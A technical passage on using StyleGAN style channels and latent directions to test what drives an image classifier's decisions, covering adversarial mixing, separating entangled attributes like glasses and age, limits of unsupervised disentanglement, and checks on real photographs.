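An older method avoids judging each channel by assuming that whole layers are irrelevant. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, divided StyleGAN's layer-wise vectors into a coarse part $z_c$ and a fine part $z_f$. They assumed that the fine part tells nothing more about the label $y$:

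$$P(y \mid z_c, z_f) = P(y \mid z_c)$$

The search keeps the coarse part of a real image and looks for the fine part that most confuses the classifier. Under the assumption, the original label is still correct, so the classifier can train on the result:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z_f}\, L\big(f_\theta(G(z_c, z_f)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss of the classifier $f_\theta$. A tester can use the inner search alone to generate tests.

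For a smile classifier, this training raised accuracy on the test photographs from 90.22% to 92.29%, eliminating about a fifth of the errors. Using random fine parts instead raised it only to 90.36%. Since accuracy improved on real photographs, most of the generated images probably kept their label.

The search also helped when some variations were rare. In an experiment with coloured digits, 99.9% of the digits used to train the generator were red. A simple classifier trained with the search reached 85.00% accuracy on digits in all colours, compared with 53.56% for random mixing. When the generator's training colours were balanced, random mixing did slightly better (88.55% against 85.07%).

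Gowal and colleagues admit that people often don't know which variations should leave the label unchanged. The answer depends heavily on the task. For faces, they treated layers at 128 pixels and above as fine, and assumed that varying these layers wouldn't change the label. In StyleGAN2, Wu and colleagues found the smile channel in a 16-pixel layer, well inside the coarse part, and the lipstick channel in a 128-pixel layer. The assumption is therefore reasonable for a smile classifier but probably wrong for one that detects lipstick.

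### Separating glasses from age

Changing a single style channel often alters more than one visible feature. In a hypothetical example, a smile classifier gives a face a score of 0.90. The tester raises one style channel, glasses appear, and the score drops to 0.60. The person also looks older, so either change could have caused the drop.

The tester needs two more edits, one that adds glasses without ageing the face and one that ages the face without adding glasses. One way to make them is with supervised directions. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) finds these by training a classifier for each attribute and labelling 500,000 generated faces. It then fits a flat boundary in the latent space between faces with and without the attribute. The direction $n$ at right angles to the boundary changes the attribute fastest.

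If $n_g$ is the direction for glasses and $n_a$ the one for age, both of length 1, the part of the glasses direction that doesn't affect age is

$$n_g - (n_g^{T} n_a)\,n_a$$

If $n_g^{T} n_a = 0.6$, each step toward glasses is also 0.6 of a step toward old age, and the formula removes that part. Swapping the two directions gives an edit that changes only age. A tester using style channels can instead try another glasses channel (Wu and colleagues found four) and use the wrinkle and grey-hair channels to change age.

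Suppose the edits give these scores.

| | Apparent age unchanged | Looks older |
|---|---|---|
| No glasses | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Glasses | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Glasses alone lower the score by 0.05 and age alone by 0.22. Together they lower it by 0.30, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects (0.27). Age is the main cause of the drop, although most people would have named glasses as the visible change.

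One face is not enough, so the tester repeats the edits on new seeds. If the effect of glasses has a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15 over 50 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about −0.09 to −0.01, so the effect is probably real but small.

People should judge whether the apparent age stayed the same, because an age classifier may itself react to glasses, as the one StylEx examined did. They should also check that the smile hasn't weakened. Wu and colleagues found that high cheekbones and smiling were linked in their generator, so an edit to the shape of the face can also change the expression.

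### Can a generator learn separate features without labels?

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee disentanglement. A simple case shows why. Suppose $z_1$ controls a digit's slant and $z_2$ its stroke width, and both are independent standard Gaussians. Now define

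$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second generator that converts them back to the original numbers and then draws the digit produces exactly the same collection of images, so the images can't show which generator is right. But in the second generator, changing either $z_1'$ or $z_2'$ changes both slant and width.

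The researchers also trained over 12,000 VAE-type models with six methods designed to encourage disentanglement. The random seed and hyperparameters affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the researchers could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusion with over 14,000 models.

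The theorem shows that disentanglement can't be guaranteed for arbitrary models and data. Locatello and colleagues say it may still be possible in practice if the model's built-in assumptions suit the data. StyleGAN's layers may provide such assumptions, since its style channels scored well for disentanglement when Wu and colleagues tested them. But that test used trained attribute classifiers, so it depended on labels. Testers should also check each channel they use, because a generator known for disentanglement can still have channels that aren't disentangled.

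### Features that occur together

Features often occur together in the training data, which is another difficulty that labels don't remove. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) gives the example of a generator that links glasses with age because old people are more likely than young people to wear them.

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), Träuble, Creager and colleagues explain why training encourages this. Tall people tend to have long feet, so a generator with independent latent numbers for height and foot length would produce too many tall people with short feet. It would therefore match the data less well than one that mixes the two. They proved that a model with independent latent numbers can match such data exactly only if it mixes the features. They also trained 4,260 models and found that the correlations in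 the data reappeared in the latent space.

This is a serious problem for testing because a classifier is most likely to learn a shortcut when two features occur together. If nearly all the smiling people in the training photographs are young, the smile classifier may rely on youth, and a generator trained on the same photographs will have difficulty separating smiling from youth.

Träuble and colleagues found that a few labels used after training can separate the features. Another remedy is to train on pairs of images that differ in only a few features, such as neighbouring frames of a video. The projection formula also works when the link is moderate. But if $n_g^{T} n_a$ is 0.95, the tester must move about 3.2 times as far to add the same glasses, and the image may leave the generator's training range. If the generator cannot produce the combination at all, the tester needs real photographs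 or a generator trained on other data.

### Agreeing on what changed

Naming a channel takes human judgement, and Wu and colleagues decided for themselves which channels were meaningful. A name can also be too broad. For example, a channel called "glasses" may add only thick black frames, and the classifier may have no trouble with thin ones.

StylEx tested whether people could recognise a channel without naming it. Participants saw two examples of one channel's effect, then had to pick out the same effect from two new animations. They chose correctly 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. A tester can do the same with a few colleagues and drop any channel they can't recognise or describe in similar words. DETECT's yes-or-no question to a vision-language model takes less effort, but it only shows whether the relevant feature changed, so someone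 still has to name the spurious one.

### Checking the feature on real images

One way to check a feature is to edit it in real photographs, after inverting the generator to find their latent representations. Wu and colleagues found that fitting the style channels directly gave the closest copies, but changing those channels afterwards often caused artefacts. Fitting $w$ gave less accurate copies that were easier to edit naturally. As a compromise, they started from a trained encoder's estimate and refined it with only 50 steps of optimisation.

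These edits depend on the generator, so unedited photographs are better evidence. To test the effect of glasses, the tester can photograph 100 smiling people with and without them, keeping the expression and lighting the same. Suppose the classifier misses 12 smiles only when the person wears glasses and two only when the person doesn't. If glasses made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

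To test the effect of age with photographs, the tester has to compare older and younger people who are similar in other ways, such as glasses, lighting and strength of smile, because the same person can't be photographed at two ages on the same day. If the classifier misses more smiles among the older people, as it did on the edited faces, the developers have good reason to add photographs of smiling older people to the training data.
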